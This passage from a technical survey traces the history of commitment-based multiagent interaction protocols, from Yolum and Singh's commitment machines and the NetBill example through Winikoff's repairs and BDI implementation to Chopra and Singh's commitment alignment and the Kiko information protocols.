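| 1. CT requests a quote | request | None |
| 2. MR sends a quote | request | CC(MR, CT, accept, goods); CC(MR, CT, pay, receipt) |
| 3. CT accepts | request | C(MR, CT, goods); CC(CT, MR, goods, pay); CC(MR, CT, pay, receipt) |
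| 4. MR sends the goods | request, goods | C(CT, MR, pay); CC(MR, CT, pay, receipt) |
| 5. CT pays | request, goods, pay | C(MR, CT, receipt) |
| 6. MR sends the receipt | request, goods, pay, receipt | None |

The third step, acceptance, is the most important. As in Alessia's deal with Bob, it makes the merchant's first promise unconditional but leaves the customer's commitment conditional, so the merchant has to move first. When the customer pays, the merchant's promise of a receipt becomes unconditional too.

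Now suppose the merchant starts by sending the goods.

| Step | Facts | Commitments in force |
|---|---|---|
| 1. MR sends the goods | goods | CC(MR, CT, pay, receipt) |
| 2. CT pays | goods, pay | C(MR, CT, receipt) |
| 3. MR sends the receipt | goods, pay, receipt | None |

The exchange now takes three messages instead of six, and both parties still get what they wanted. After the first step, however, the customer has promised nothing and can ignore the goods without breaking the protocol. Yolum and Singh, in *Reasoning About Commitments in the Event Calculus* (2004), compare this to "try before you buy" software. The comparison is a little loose, because NetBill's goods are encrypted and useless until the receipt arrives with the key, but the encryption does explain why a merchant could risk sending them unasked.

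The 2001 machine did not allow the second sale as first defined, because its original set M had no meaning for "the goods have arrived and the merchant will send a receipt on payment". In the longer version of *Commitment Machines*, Yolum and Singh added that meaning and another for a customer who accepts before seeing a quote. Seven new transitions followed logically from these additions, including one that lets the merchant advertise. Deriving transitions this way is less work and less error-prone than drawing them by hand, but the designer still had to foresee the two situations.

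### When a sale may end

At first, Yolum and Singh listed the states in which a sale could end: after a request, after a quote, or once the goods, payment and receipt had all changed hands. In *Flexible Protocol Specification and Execution*, Yolum and Singh (2002) replaced the list with the rule that a run of the protocol is complete when no unconditional commitment is pending. If one is still pending when the agents stop, its debtor has broken it.

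A conditional commitment does not prevent a sale from ending, because nobody can violate it until its condition comes true. The ordinary sale may therefore end after step 1 or 2, but not after step 3, 4 or 5, when someone has an unconditional commitment. The goods-first sale may end after its first step, when the customer has the encrypted goods and the merchant has nothing in return.

That ending is allowed but hardly desirable. The test shows only that no agent has broken a commitment, whereas the agents presumably took part to get goods or money. A sale in which nobody sends a message also passes. Yolum and Singh (2007) describe a worse case in *Enacting Protocols by Commitment Concession*. The merchant commits to sending the goods if the customer pays, and the customer commits to paying if the merchant sends the goods. Each waits for the other, and neither has broken a commitment. They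 point out that a protocol specifies which messages are allowed and what they do, but leaves each agent to decide what to send. They propose that the agents take turns making slightly stronger commitments, so that each takes on risk in small steps.

Returned goods give a milder example. In the 2004 paper, Yolum and Singh add a seventh action, with which the customer sends the goods back. It makes "goods" false again and releases the customer from paying. If she uses it after step 4 of the ordinary sale, the only commitment left is the merchant's conditional promise of a receipt, so the sale may end there, although no one has bought anything. (Only a creditor or the context can release a debtor, so the merchant has in effect agreed to every return in advance by joining the protocol.)

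A merchant might want to accept returns only of damaged goods. In classical logic, a rule that customers may not cancel their commitment to pay would contradict a rule that they may cancel when the goods are damaged. The designer would have to rewrite the first rule for every new exception. In *Nonmonotonic Commitment Machines* (2003), Chopra and Singh used a logic of default rules, which hold unless other information contradicts them. They entered NetBill's rules into a program called CCalc and used it to find a run of at most three steps that ended with the goods returned. In that run, the customer accepts, the merchant sends goods that turn out to be damaged, and the customer returns them and cancels her commitment to pay. Chopra and Singh admitted that they could not yet satisfactorily prove their NetBill rules correct and complete.

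The test for a complete run also has a weakness, since it depends on knowing when the run is over. An unconditional commitment requires only that its outcome eventually come true. A merchant who has withheld a receipt for a month can say it is on its way without contradicting these rules. In *Representing and monitoring social commitments using the event calculus*, Chesani, Mello and colleagues (2012) wrote that social commitments had yet to be taken up. They blamed shortcomings in the existing languages and proposed new rules that could handle data and measured time.

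### Letting an agent plan its own path

Yolum and Singh wrote the 2002 and 2004 versions in the event calculus, a logic that Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot had introduced in 1986 for reasoning about what events change. Its basic idea is that a property holds from the moment an event initiates it until another event terminates it. Yolum and Singh treat commitments as properties of this kind. The rule for detaching a commitment, for example, becomes

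Initiates(e, C(x, y, p), t) ← HoldsAt(CC(x, y, q, p), t) ∧ Happens(e, t) ∧ Initiates(e, q, t)

The rule reads from right to left. If event e happens at time t and makes q true while the conditional commitment is in force, e also creates the unconditional commitment. A companion rule ends the conditional commitment.

This version improves on the 2001 machine in two ways. An event can now terminate a fact. In the earlier machine, facts could only accumulate, so it could not describe returned goods. The designer also no longer lists situations. A protocol is a set of statements about what each action starts and stops, and an agent may begin with any action whose preconditions hold.

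An agent can then treat the protocol as a planning problem. Yolum and Singh used an existing planner by Murray Shanahan, which works backwards from a goal to events that would bring it about. They started it with no facts or commitments and set the goal that the goods, payment and receipt had all been sent. The planner produced three runs:

- quote, accept, goods, payment, receipt
- accept, goods, payment, receipt
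- goods, payment, receipt

These include three cases that the original diagram had ruled out: the merchant advertises, the customer trusts the merchant, or the goods are sent first. If the other party does something unexpected, the agent can plan again from the current state of the sale.

Any planner that knows the effects of actions could do some of this. Yolum and Singh explain what commitments add by comparing their approach with ConGolog, a system by Yves Lespérance and colleagues that also replans but describes actions only by the facts they change. Suppose a merchant has sent a quote, the customer has accepted, and then nothing happens. A description in terms of facts records the quote and the acceptance, but commitments also imply that the merchant must now send the goods and that the customer must pay when they arrive. Without commitments, one would have to look inside the agents'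 programs to learn whether the sale was in good order, which is impossible in an open system.

Knowing the commitments also helps an agent to judge a plan's risk. Sending the goods, paying and sending the receipt lead to the same final facts in any order. But if the customer pays first, the merchant has not yet committed to anything and could keep the money without breaking the protocol. Even when the merchant later sends the goods and conditionally promises a receipt on payment, that promise stays conditional, because the rule looks for the moment of payment and the moment has passed. (This is one of the faults that Winikoff and his colleagues went on to repair.)

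Yolum and Singh's planner avoided this order because they had added a precondition that the customer can pay only after the goods arrive. This protects cautious customers, but it also stops a customer who trusts the merchant from paying first. Each such precondition brings back a little of the rigidity the approach was meant to remove. Yolum and Singh present preconditions as optional and would leave the choice of order to the agents. An agent's plan also includes actions by the other party, but that party is bound only by its own commitments.

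In their 2004 paper, Yolum and Singh add prohibitions, which they define as acts by one agent that commit another agent never to do something, such as send advertisements. This fits poorly with Singh's own principles. Elsewhere in their scheme, only the debtor can create a commitment. They note that in many settings only agents in authority should be able to issue prohibitions, but they do not model authority.

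### Compiling the rules away

To plan at run time, an agent must be able to reason in logic, which takes computing time and makes its program larger. In the 2001 paper, Yolum and Singh therefore showed how to turn a commitment machine into a finite state machine that a much simpler agent can follow.

Each meaning becomes a state, and the state in which nothing holds becomes the start state. The procedure then adds a transition for action a from one state to another if the second state's meaning follows from the first's together with a's effect, adds something the first did not contain, and is the strongest meaning that follows, so that no information is lost.

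For example, a machine with two actions, "offer" and "accept", has four meanings: nothing, an offer, an acceptance, and both. From "nothing", each action leads to its own meaning. From "offer", accepting leads to "both", because moving to "acceptance" would lose the offer. Offering again adds nothing, so it has no arrow. The machine has four arrows in total, and the agents can reach "both" in either order.

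Yolum and Singh proved that the compiled machine is deterministic (an action never leads from one state to two different ones) and sound (it never allows a run that the commitment machine forbids). Completeness, which means that the compiled machine can achieve the effect of every permitted run from the start state, requires M to contain a meaning that covers both of any two separate facts that can hold together. Otherwise, the procedure may find no strongest meaning and leave out the arrow.

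A designer can meet the condition by adding the missing combinations. The longer version of the paper gives the maximum size of the enlarged machine as the number of meanings times the number of actions, which makes growth at most quadratic. This bound looks too low, because each combination of actions with unrelated effects needs its own state. Three such actions can occur in eight combinations, and ten in 1,024. NetBill avoids the problem because its actions depend heavily on one another.

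The compiled machine still gives an agent more freedom than the original diagram, because the procedure finds every shortcut that the meanings allow, while a person drawing arrows might miss some or add useless ones. However, the agent loses the reason for each arrow. It can follow the goods-first path but cannot work out that paying first is risky, and if a new action such as returning goods becomes available, somebody has to compile the machine again.

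### Catching a broken promise

All of this assumes that somebody can tell which commitments are pending. In an open system, an observer has to rely on messages and may not have seen them all. Venkatraman and Singh had already worked on this problem in *Verifying Compliance with Commitment Protocols* (1999), using a fish market as their example. An auctioneer announces a price for a bucket of fish. If exactly one bidder answers "Yes", that bidder gets the fish. If nobody does, the auctioneer lowers the price, and if several do, the auctioneer raises it. Announcing a price commits the auctioneer to supply the fish to a sole bidder, and a second "Yes" releases the auctioneer from that commitment. Answering "Yes" commits the bidder to pay on receiving the fish.

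An observer first has to know the order of events, but agents on separate machines share no clock. Venkatraman and Singh used vector clocks, an established technique in which every message carries a list of counters, one for each agent. An agent raises its own counter whenever it sends or receives a message, and on receiving one it also raises its other counters to any higher values in the message. In their sample run, the auctioneer offers the fish at 50 to the first bidder with the list [1,0,0] and to the second with [2,0,0]. The first bidder's "No" carries [1,2,0], and the leading 1 shows that it followed the first announcement. The second bidder's "No" carries [2,0,2]. Neither reply's list is at least as high as the other's in every position, so the order of the replies is left open. This is harmless because neither bidder had heard the other.

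Each agent arranges the messages it has sent or received into this partial order. It then runs a model checker, a program that tests whether a formula about time holds, such as "the auctioneer eventually supplies the fish or is released". Engineers normally use model checkers on a design, to cover everything a program might do. Vendors of agents may keep their designs secret, so Venkatraman and Singh check only the run that took place. Their method can therefore detect that an agent broke the protocol, but not prove that it will always comply.

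To reach the right verdict, the observer must see every message that creates or resolves the commitments in question, including any that could release the debtor. Venkatraman and Singh arranged for creditors to see what happens to the commitments owed to them. For instance, a debtor that delegates a commitment must notify both the creditor and the new debtor. If a winning bidder backs out, the auctioneer can prove it at once.

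A bidder is in a weaker position because its own messages may not show whether the auctioneer cheated. If the first bidder says "Yes" at 40 and receives no fish, the auctioneer may have cheated, or the second bidder may also have said "Yes". The two bidders can find out which happened by combining their records. In a market where everyone shouts, anyone within earshot can tell without help.

Venkatraman and Singh also assumed that every message arrives and that no agent forges a timestamp. The second assumption is a strong one for a method meant to catch misbehaving agents, since an agent that would keep the money might also lie about when the money arrived. They left faked messages and false denials of receipt to future work. For now, they suggested, a wronged agent could complain to the context, which might ask for certified logs of the messages before penalising anyone.

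## Winikoff's repairs and implementation, 2004–2007

Winikoff and colleagues found that Yolum and Singh's rules for updating commitments gave wrong results when agents took familiar steps in an unusual order. When such rules are wrong, even an observer with a complete log can miss a broken commitment.

In the ordinary NetBill sale, the customer owes payment once she has accepted and the goods have arrived. If the merchant sends the goods before she accepts, she should owe the same amount. Under the old rules, however, she owes nothing, because the goods arrived before her commitment existed. The sale may therefore end with the goods delivered and accepted but not paid for.

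Commitments that depended on other commitments had a similar fault. The merchant's quote commits it to send the goods if the customer commits to pay for them. Suppose she misunderstands the protocol and pays without first committing to. The merchant then owes her a receipt and sends one. It never owes her the goods, even though she has done more than it asked, because its commitment depended on her committing to pay.

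NetBill's precondition that the goods arrive before payment should have ruled out early payment. But Yolum and Singh had attached the condition to the effect of paying, not to the action. An agent could send its card details early and record that nothing had changed, although the merchant now had the details. Winikoff and colleagues moved the condition to the action, so an agent planning its next step no longer considers paying early. An agent can still break this rule, but others can detect the violation.

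### The corrected rules

The main repair separates what an action is meant to create from what it does create, which now depends on what already holds.

| The action is meant to create | What already holds | What it creates |
|---|---|---|
| C(x, y, p) | p | Nothing |
| C(x, y, p) | Not p | C(x, y, p) |
| CC(x, y, q, p) | p | Nothing |
| CC(x, y, q, p) | q but not p | C(x, y, p) |
| CC(x, y, q, p) | Neither | CC(x, y, q, p) |

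The fourth row deals with the customer who accepts after the goods have come.

| Step | Commitments under the old rules | Commitments under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1. MR sends the goods | CC(MR, CT, pay, receipt) | CC(MR, CT, pay, receipt) |
| 2. CT accepts | CC(CT, MR, goods, pay); CC(MR, CT, pay, receipt) | C(CT, MR, pay); CC(MR, CT, pay, receipt) |
| May the sale end here? | Yes | No |

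The same row covers a customer who pays before the merchant promises a receipt. That promise now binds the merchant at once.

To repair promises about promises, Winikoff and colleagues introduced implied commitments. An implied commitment is one that counts as holding, although it may not be on the list of commitments in force, because something at least as strong holds. There are three cases:

- If p is true, C(x, y, p) is implied.
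- If p is true, CC(x, y, q, p) is implied, whatever q is.
- If C(x, y, p) is in force or implied, so is CC(x, y, q, p).

Under the second case, a customer who has paid counts as having committed to pay if the goods arrive. Her payment therefore meets the condition in the merchant's quote, so the merchant owes her the goods as well as the receipt.

Winikoff and colleagues used software to generate every state that NetBill's agents could reach. The old rules produced 166 states and the new rules produced 16. Many of the extra states contained leftover commitments. For example, if the merchant repeated its quote after the customer had accepted, the old rules restored the merchant's conditional promise of the goods, even though an unconditional promise had already replaced it. In a smaller example, two friends want outrageous haircuts for the last day of classes, but only if both get one. The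 new rules reduced the number of states from 26 to 6 and removed a run in which one friend had to get the haircut twice.

Correct rules cannot make up for a promise that the designer forgot. For example, a designer might leave out the rule that a merchant who sends the goods also promises a receipt. The ordinary sale is unaffected, because the merchant makes the same promise in the quote. But a customer who accepts without waiting for a quote, receives the goods and pays may never get a receipt, even though nobody has broken a commitment. A planner that looks for a run with a good ending, as Yolum and Singh's did, would find one and miss the problem.

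Winikoff and colleagues therefore asked designers to label the possible endings as good, bad or neutral, and to check that agents cannot reach a bad one. An ending is bad if any agent would object to it. In NetBill, it is normally bad if a customer keeps goods she has not paid for, though a merchant whose software costs almost nothing to copy might not object.

### Turning a protocol into BDI programs

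A commitment machine specifies which actions are open to an agent, but a programmer still has to write the agent. Winikoff (2007) pointed out in *Implementing Commitment-Based Interactions* that BDI languages gave little help with this, because nearly all of them offered only a command for sending a message. The one exception he knew of was STAPLE, a language based on joint intentions, but he thought its heavy use of logic made it impractical for non-specialists.

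Winikoff wrote his translation for a small language that he assembled from features common to several real ones, including Jason and 3APL. A program in it is a collection of plans of the form

event : condition ← steps

When the event occurs, the agent finds the plans that it triggers, keeps those whose conditions follow from its beliefs, and carries out one of them. Each action in the protocol becomes a plan for the agent that performs it and another for the agent that receives the message. These are the plans for accepting a quote:

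Customer: *interact* : not accept ← add accept to beliefs; send "accept"

Merchant: *receive "accept"* : true ← add accept to beliefs; *interact*

The event *interact* means it is the agent's turn. On its turn, the customer's agent checks that the customer has not already accepted, records the acceptance and sends the message. The merchant's agent also records the acceptance and then takes its turn. An action with a precondition needs a third plan, for a recipient whose records show that the precondition is false. For example, a customer's agent reports an error if it gets a receipt without having paid.

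In these plans, "accept" stands for the commitment CC(CT, MR, goods, pay), which a standard BDI language could not interpret. Winikoff made three changes. The first lets an agent's beliefs hold commitments, including commitments nested in other commitments. Languages that store beliefs as logical terms, such as Jason and 3APL, already allow this, but JACK, an extension of Java, would need modifying.

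The second change widens the test of what follows from an agent's beliefs, so that it covers implied commitments. Without this, a customer who had already paid would satisfy "not accept", and her agent might send a pointless acceptance. Winikoff also added a rule that CC(x, y, q, p) together with q implies C(x, y, p). (The printed rule concludes p itself, which would let a merchant infer that it had been paid from a promise to pay, but his program has the correct version.)

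Third, the agent must update its commitments whenever it adds a belief, detaching any whose condition now holds and discharging any whose outcome now holds. For example, if the goods have arrived before the customer accepts, adding "accept" to her agent's beliefs immediately produces C(CT, MR, pay). The update also deletes a conditional commitment when the agent already has the unconditional one.

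The agents also need plans for ending the sale. At first, Winikoff let an agent send "done" whenever no unconditional commitment was pending. This check has to ignore implied commitments, or a customer who had paid would still count as committed to paying and the sale could never end. This check alone would let agents stop before they had bought or sold anything, so he also required the goods, payment and receipt to have all changed hands. Commitments mainly stop an agent from finishing while it still owes something, so the programmer has to build in the aim of completing a sale.

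An agent can also have private conditions, such as a maximum price, and Winikoff warned that these can leave it with nothing to do. Suppose a customer's agent has asked for a quote and the price is too high. It won't accept, it can't pay for goods that have not arrived, and it can't send "done" because nothing has changed hands. The programmer would have to add a plan for abandoning the purchase, and even then the merchant's quote would still stand. In the 2005 paper, Winikoff and colleagues had noted that an agent might delete its records of a sale that seemed finished, only for the other party to take up an old conditional promise, but they left this problem unsolved.

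### Letting agents act without taking turns

So far, each message has passed the turn to the other agent. This fails even with two agents, as in NetBill. Suppose the customer requests a quote, the merchant sends the goods instead, and the customer accepts. It is now the merchant's turn, but the only useful step left is for the customer to pay, so the sale is stuck even though both agents have followed the protocol.

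Winikoff considered letting an agent act twice in a row if a commitment requires its second action. That would let this sale proceed, since the customer owes payment, but it does not work in general. For example, a customer might have to give both her size and her address before a merchant can quote a price. After she gives her size, the merchant has nothing to do, and no commitment requires her to give the address.

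The agents could instead work out who can act in each state. If only one can, it is that agent's turn. But in seven of NetBill's sixteen states, both can act. At the start, for instance, the customer can request or accept, and the merchant can quote or send the goods. In three of the seven, the customer's only option is to request a quote she no longer needs, but the agents would still have to settle who goes first. Negotiating this each time would be slow, and the negotiation itself could stall if each agent told the other to go first. A fixed rule, such as always letting the customer act first, would work but would be arbitrary.

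Winikoff's preferred solution was to drop turns. Winikoff (2006) had already objected that commitment machines relied on a single, centralised state, and had defined distributed commitment machines as a more realistic model. When agents run on separate computers, each has to keep its own copy of the state and update it as messages arrive. If two agents act at once, their messages cross and their copies differ, at least for a while. The copies might then stay different, or an agent might receive a message about an action that its own copy does not allow.

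The repaired rules help the customer's and merchant's copies agree when their messages cross. Suppose the customer accepts just as the merchant sends the goods. The customer's copy records the acceptance before the goods, while the merchant's records them in the reverse order. Under the old rules, the customer's copy would show that she owed payment, but the merchant's would show only a conditional promise. Under the new rules, both copies show that she owes payment.

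To generalise this, Winikoff called an action monotonic if it does not directly delete any fact or commitment. It may still discharge a commitment by making its outcome true. Two monotonic actions commute, meaning that they lead to the same state in either order, provided that the agents can perform both. A commitment machine is locally monotonic if, in every state, at least one of these holds:

- only one agent has actions that it can perform, or
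- every action that any agent can perform is monotonic.

Winikoff proved that in a locally monotonic commitment machine, all agents are in the same state once they have processed all messages, and no errors can occur. He compared this to proving that switching off all the traffic lights would cause no accidents.

The proof starts from the first point where the copies differ. One agent has performed action a, and another has performed action b before hearing about a. Two agents could act in the same state, one by doing a and the other by doing b, so both actions must be monotonic. Doing a has therefore not made b impossible, and the first agent can apply b when the message arrives. It then reaches the same state as the second agent, which did b and then applied a.

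Now suppose that the first agent records another action, c, before news of b arrives. A different agent must have performed c, because if the agent that did b had also done c, the news of b would have arrived first. Action b is still possible when c is recorded, so two agents could act at that point. Therefore c must be monotonic too, and the same argument applies. The argument can be repeated for any number of actions until the copies agree again.

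The last step assumes that messages arrive in the order in which they were sent. Winikoff noted that TCP, the standard internet protocol for reliable connections, provides this. It is enough for two agents, but TCP orders messages only within each connection. Suppose a bank tells a merchant and a customer that a payment has gone through, and the merchant then sends a receipt. The receipt may reach the customer before the bank's message does, and her agent would report an error. Winikoff's model avoids this by putting all messages in one global queue, which agents on separate machines don't have. (Later researchers looked for ways to reach agreement without ordered delivery.)

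The theorem also assumes that no precondition contains a negation, such as "the room is not booked". Otherwise one agent could make another's action impossible by adding a fact, even if both actions were monotonic. Private conditions may contain negations because only the agent performing the action checks them. A precondition may also require a commitment, and an implied commitment satisfies it. For example, a customer's payment removes her commitment to pay from the list, but the commitment is still implied, so an action that requires it remains possible.

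Monotonicity excludes actions that delete facts or commitments. In the 2005 version of NetBill, sending a quote deleted the customer's request, so if a request and a quote crossed, the merchant's copy would show an outstanding request and the customer's would not. The 2007 version keeps the request, which makes every NetBill action monotonic but prevents the customer's agent from asking for a second quote. Returning goods deletes a fact, and cancelling a commitment or releasing its debtor deletes a commitment, so the theorem covers these actions only in states where no other agent can act. This is a substantial restriction because Singh wanted agents to be able to revoke commitments when circumstances changed.

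In the program, the change is tiny. The plan for accepting now ends with a further *interact*, so that the customer's agent can carry on without waiting for a reply:

Customer: *interact* : not accept ← add accept to beliefs; send "accept"; *interact*

### Finding the right commitments

A programmer can use this translation only if somebody has already designed the protocol. Yolum and Singh had given little guidance on which commitments a designer should choose, so Winikoff's *Designing Commitment-Based Agent Interactions* (2006) offered a process for choosing them. The designer starts with a story about one successful interaction. In Winikoff's example, an organiser proposes a meeting time and two participants confirm that they are free. The organiser asks a venue manager which rooms are available, then asks to book one. The manager books it, the organiser pays and confirms the meeting,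 and everyone attends.

The designer first notes what triggers each step and what must be true before the agent is willing to take it. For example, the manager will book a room only if the organiser has paid. But in the story the payment comes later, so the manager would wait forever.

Next, the designer fills such gaps with commitments. As the organiser is going to pay eventually, the manager can accept a promise of payment instead. But the organiser won't promise to pay for a room that might never be booked, so the promise becomes conditional:

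CC(organiser, manager, room booked, paid)

The organiser makes this commitment when asking for the room, and the manager can then go ahead. Each participant likewise commits to attend if the organiser confirms the meeting. The designer repeats this process until every step's conditions hold by the time the agents reach it.

The third stage loosens the order of the story. The participants can check their diaries at the same time, and the organiser can pay before or after the meeting. If the participants have already agreed on a time, the agents should be able to start by booking the room. To allow this, Winikoff groups steps that serve the same goal and lets the agents begin a group only if they have not yet achieved its goal. For instance, the organiser can ask about venues only if no room is booked.

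The designer then considers what else might happen. If no room is available, the agents can stop, since none of them has an unconditional commitment. If they should look for another date instead, the designer has to add an action that withdraws the agreed time.

Finally, the designer collects the actions and checks for bad endings. Winikoff found one in his own example, although every step had looked sensible on its own. The organiser could book and pay for the room and then never confirm the meeting, leaving nobody committed to attend. He suggested making the participants' promises depend on the room being booked, or having the organiser commit to confirming the meeting when paying.

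The design process does not fit the later theorem very well. Its third stage adds conditions such as "the room is not booked", which are negated preconditions, and the theorem excludes these. Suppose an organiser already knows which rooms are free and asks to book one, then asks for the list of venues just as the manager makes the booking. The manager's copy now shows a booked room, so the organiser's question causes an error. The designer could avoid this by making the condition private to the organiser, but the action that withdraws an agreed time would still delete something.

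Winikoff compared the result with a conventional protocol for the same meeting. Unlike the conventional version, the new one let the agents start midway, skip a question whose answer they knew, and choose when to pay. These are real gains in flexibility, but they come from a single example, and Winikoff designed both versions.

### How far Winikoff tested the approach

The evidence for the BDI translation is also thin. Winikoff programmed NetBill in 3APL and made each agent choose at random among its available actions. He ran the program with the customer starting and then with the merchant starting, and printed sample runs with strict turn-taking and with none. These runs show that the translation can produce a working program whose agents complete a sale in several ways.

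Winikoff wrote the wider test of beliefs into the NetBill program and inserted the update by hand after each change of belief. Because he did not change the 3APL language itself, another programmer would have had to do the same. He thought automating the translation would be easy but had not done it.

Winikoff also left empirical evaluation for later. The closest experiment tested Hermes, a method that he and Christopher Cheong had developed for designing interactions around goals instead of commitments. Winikoff reported that Hermes produced significantly more flexible and robust designs than the message-based part of Prometheus, an established design method. This suggests that designers can gain by not starting from messages, but it does not show that they should start from commitments. He proposed comparing Hermes with a design process for commitment machines, such as his own.

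## Keeping agents in agreement when messages are delayed, 2008–2025

Winikoff's theorem about agents that act without taking turns does not cover a promise that one agent withdraws while another can still act on it. *Multiagent Commitment Alignment* (Chopra and Singh, 2009) shows how two honest agents can end up disagreeing in this case. In its example, a seller called Bookie offers Alice a book for $12. Alice sends her payment, but Bookie has already sent a cancellation, and the two messages cross.

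| Moment | Alice's record | Bookie's record |
|---|---|---|
| The offer has arrived | CC(Bookie, Alice, $12, book) | CC(Bookie, Alice, $12, book) |
| Alice has paid and Bookie has cancelled, but neither message has arrived | C(Bookie, Alice, book) | None |
| Both messages have arrived | C(Bookie, Alice, book) | None |

Alice paid before she received Bookie's cancellation, and Bookie cancelled before he received her payment, so each considers the other's message too late. Both have now seen every message, so waiting will not resolve their disagreement.

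Chopra and Singh call agents aligned if, whenever a creditor infers that a commitment holds, its debtor infers this too. The definition is one-sided because a creditor is let down only when the debtor doesn't recognize the commitment, as when Alice is waiting for a book that Bookie does not think he owes. A debtor who thinks it owes too much disappoints nobody. Agents can also fall out of alignment by giving a message different meanings, as when a trader takes a broker's report of the last share price for an offer to sell. Chopra and Singh had worked on that problem in 2008. The remaining problem was that agents may see different messages, or the same messages in a different order.

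One remedy is to make agents acknowledge each other's messages before the messages take effect. But Bookie would then need Alice's approval to cancel or even discharge his commitment, which Chopra and Singh thought incompatible with his autonomy. Another remedy is to number every commitment so that agents can tell which one a message is about, but commitments combine. If Bookie has promised one book on payment of $12 and, under another number, a second book on the same condition, he has also promised both books on payment of $12. This combined commitment has no number of its own, so the agents would have to keep track of which commitments it came from.

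### Rules for crossed messages

Chopra and Singh instead changed what the messages do. Their rules compare commitments by strength:

CC(x, y, q, p) is at least as strong as CC(x, y, r, s) if r entails q and p entails s

In other words, the stronger commitment promises at least as much and asks no more in return. Two books for $12 is a stronger commitment than one book for $12. Each agent remembers which commitments its messages have created, cancelled or released, and applies these rules:

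- A message that creates a commitment has no effect if that commitment, or a stronger one, has held before.
- A cancellation or release removes the commitment and every weaker one. It has no effect if a strictly stronger commitment is in force.
- An agent treats a cancelled or released commitment as having held before, even if the message creating it has not arrived yet.

Suppose Bookie repeats an unanswered offer just as Alice rejects it. If each agent believed the latest message, Alice would infer that the offer stands, while Bookie would infer that it does not. Under the new rules, the repeat has no effect on Alice's record, so both infer that there is no offer. The last rule covers a rejection that Alice sends before she receives the offer. This can happen when several agents are involved, just as a group reply can arrive before the email it answers.

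The drawback is that Bookie cannot make the same offer again next month. He has to mark it as new, for example by putting an order number on the payment and the book, or else improve it. If he offers two books for $12, that also renews his promise of one book for $12, because the better offer implies it.

Delegation takes two messages. Bookie asks Charlie to take over the order, and Charlie then makes his own promise to Alice. Bookie remains bound too, unless he separately cancels. The rules require Charlie to make the promise whenever Bookie asks, so the second message does not settle the old worry about making an agent a debtor without its consent. Chopra and Singh set aside the question of when a delegation should succeed.

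Agents can also disagree because one of them knows something the other does not. Suppose Alice, who is in a basement, has promised to meet Bob at the lake if the sky is clear. When Bob sees a clear sky, he infers that she now has to come, but she has no way of knowing. A creditor who learns that a commitment's condition has come true must therefore tell the debtor, and a debtor who learns that its outcome has come true must tell the creditor. Chopra and Singh call such constraints weak because they may require an agent to send a message but do not require it to wait for one.

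Chopra and Singh saw no fundamental reason to favour Alice or Bookie when payment and cancellation cross, so the protocol needs another constraint specifying which message takes priority. If payment takes priority, Bookie must promise the book again when the money arrives. If cancellation takes priority, Alice must release him from his promise when she gets his message. Either rule restores agreement, but a dishonest Alice could abuse the first by paying after reading the cancellation, and a dishonest Bookie could abuse the second by cancelling after taking the money. Chopra and Singh treated trust as a separate problem. Releasing Bookie also does not return Alice's $12, so a designer who gives cancellation priority would want him to promise a refund as well.

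Chopra and Singh proved that agents following these rules are aligned whenever no message is in transit and every agent has sent the notices it owes. Alignment would fail if a creditor gained a commitment, or a debtor lost one, without the other agent learning of it. A creditor can gain a commitment only through a message from the debtor or because a condition has come true, which the creditor must report. A debtor can lose one only if the creditor releases the debtor, the debtor sends a cancellation, or the outcome comes true, which the debtor must report. Both agents therefore know of every such change once the messages have arrived.

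The proof assumes that the network loses no messages and delivers those from one agent to another in order. It also assumes that facts stay true once they become true, so a customer who returns goods cannot make "delivered" false again. Within these limits it goes further than Winikoff's theorem, because agents can cancel and release commitments at any time. (Chopra and Singh wrote that his solution did not support discharge either. This is too strong, since his agents discharge a commitment whenever they bring about its outcome.)

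### Separate transactions

Six years later, Chopra and Singh (2015), in *Generalized Commitment Alignment*, found serious faults in their own solution. Suppose Alice, now the seller, offers Bob one book for $12 and another for $15, and Bob pays for both just as she cancels the $15 offer. In Bob's record, the two promises have combined into a promise of both books. This is stronger than the promise she is cancelling, so her cancellation has no effect. If the protocol gives cancellation priority, Bob has to release her to restore alignment. Releasing her from the $15 book alone would also have no effect, so he must release her from both. He then loses the $12 book too, although nobody cancelled its sale. If Alice owed him a million items and cancelled one, he would have to give up all of them.

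Chopra and Singh's remedy was to give every fact and commitment a transaction number and to combine only those with the same number. A cancellation or release ends the whole transaction permanently, and an agent that wants to renew an offer must start a new one. It then doesn't matter whether a cancellation arrives before or after the offer, so the network need not deliver messages in order. They wanted this because a system that restores the order has to store early messages until the late ones arrive, which burdens fast trading systems and small devices.

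They also dropped the condition that no message be in transit, which a busy system might never meet. The new version considers each commitment separately and requires only that messages eventually arrive. The protocol also does not have to specify whether payment or cancellation takes precedence, because in effect cancellation always does. This is simpler, but a customer who pays just as the seller cancels has no claim to the book, and presumably has to ask the marketplace for her money back.

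### Protocols without a message order

Rules for alignment leave open which messages make sense in the first place. A refund makes no sense before a payment, and a customer should not both accept and reject the same offer. Yolum, Singh and Winikoff had handled such cases with preconditions, which could cause errors when a message overtook the one it depended on. In 2011 Singh introduced information protocols, which specify what an agent must know in order to send each message. Christie, Singh and Chopra (2023), in *Kiko*, give this one for a purchase:

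| Message | Sender | What the sender must know | What the message supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for a quote | Buyer | Nothing | ID, item |
| Quote | Seller | ID, item | Price |
| Buy | Buyer | ID, item, price | Done |
| Reject | Buyer | ID, price | Done |

The ID identifies the purchase, and within one purchase each piece of information can have only one value. An agent may send a message if it knows everything in the third column and does not yet know anything in the fourth. The seller cannot quote until the buyer has named an item, so the request comes before the quote even though no rule orders them. The buyer cannot both buy and reject, because both messages supply "done".

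Agents may receive messages in any order. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2025) describes a protocol in which a buyer requests an item, and then the buyer may pay and the seller may ship, in either order. If the payment arrives before the request, the seller can still ship, because the payment also contains the ID and the item. These three messages allow 12 different complete runs, if each sending and each receipt counts as an event. A duplicate message adds no information, so agents can safely resend any message the network may have lost.

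A designer can still make mistakes, such as letting two agents supply the same information. If paying and shipping both supplied "paid", the buyer and the seller could give it different values at the same moment. A program called Tango searches a protocol for such faults, and for runs that get stuck, before anyone writes the agents.

Kiko is a system for programming agents that follow such protocols. Each agent has an adapter that stores its messages and works out which messages it could send next. The adapter presents these as forms with blanks, and the programmer writes the code that fills them in. For example, when a seller quotes Bob $5 for a bat, Bob's agent gets one form for buying and one for rejecting. Its code might fill in the buying form if the price is under $20. If a bug makes the code fill in both, the adapter sends neither. Kiko keeps an agent within the protocol but does not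 work out the agent's commitments.

### Commitments as database queries

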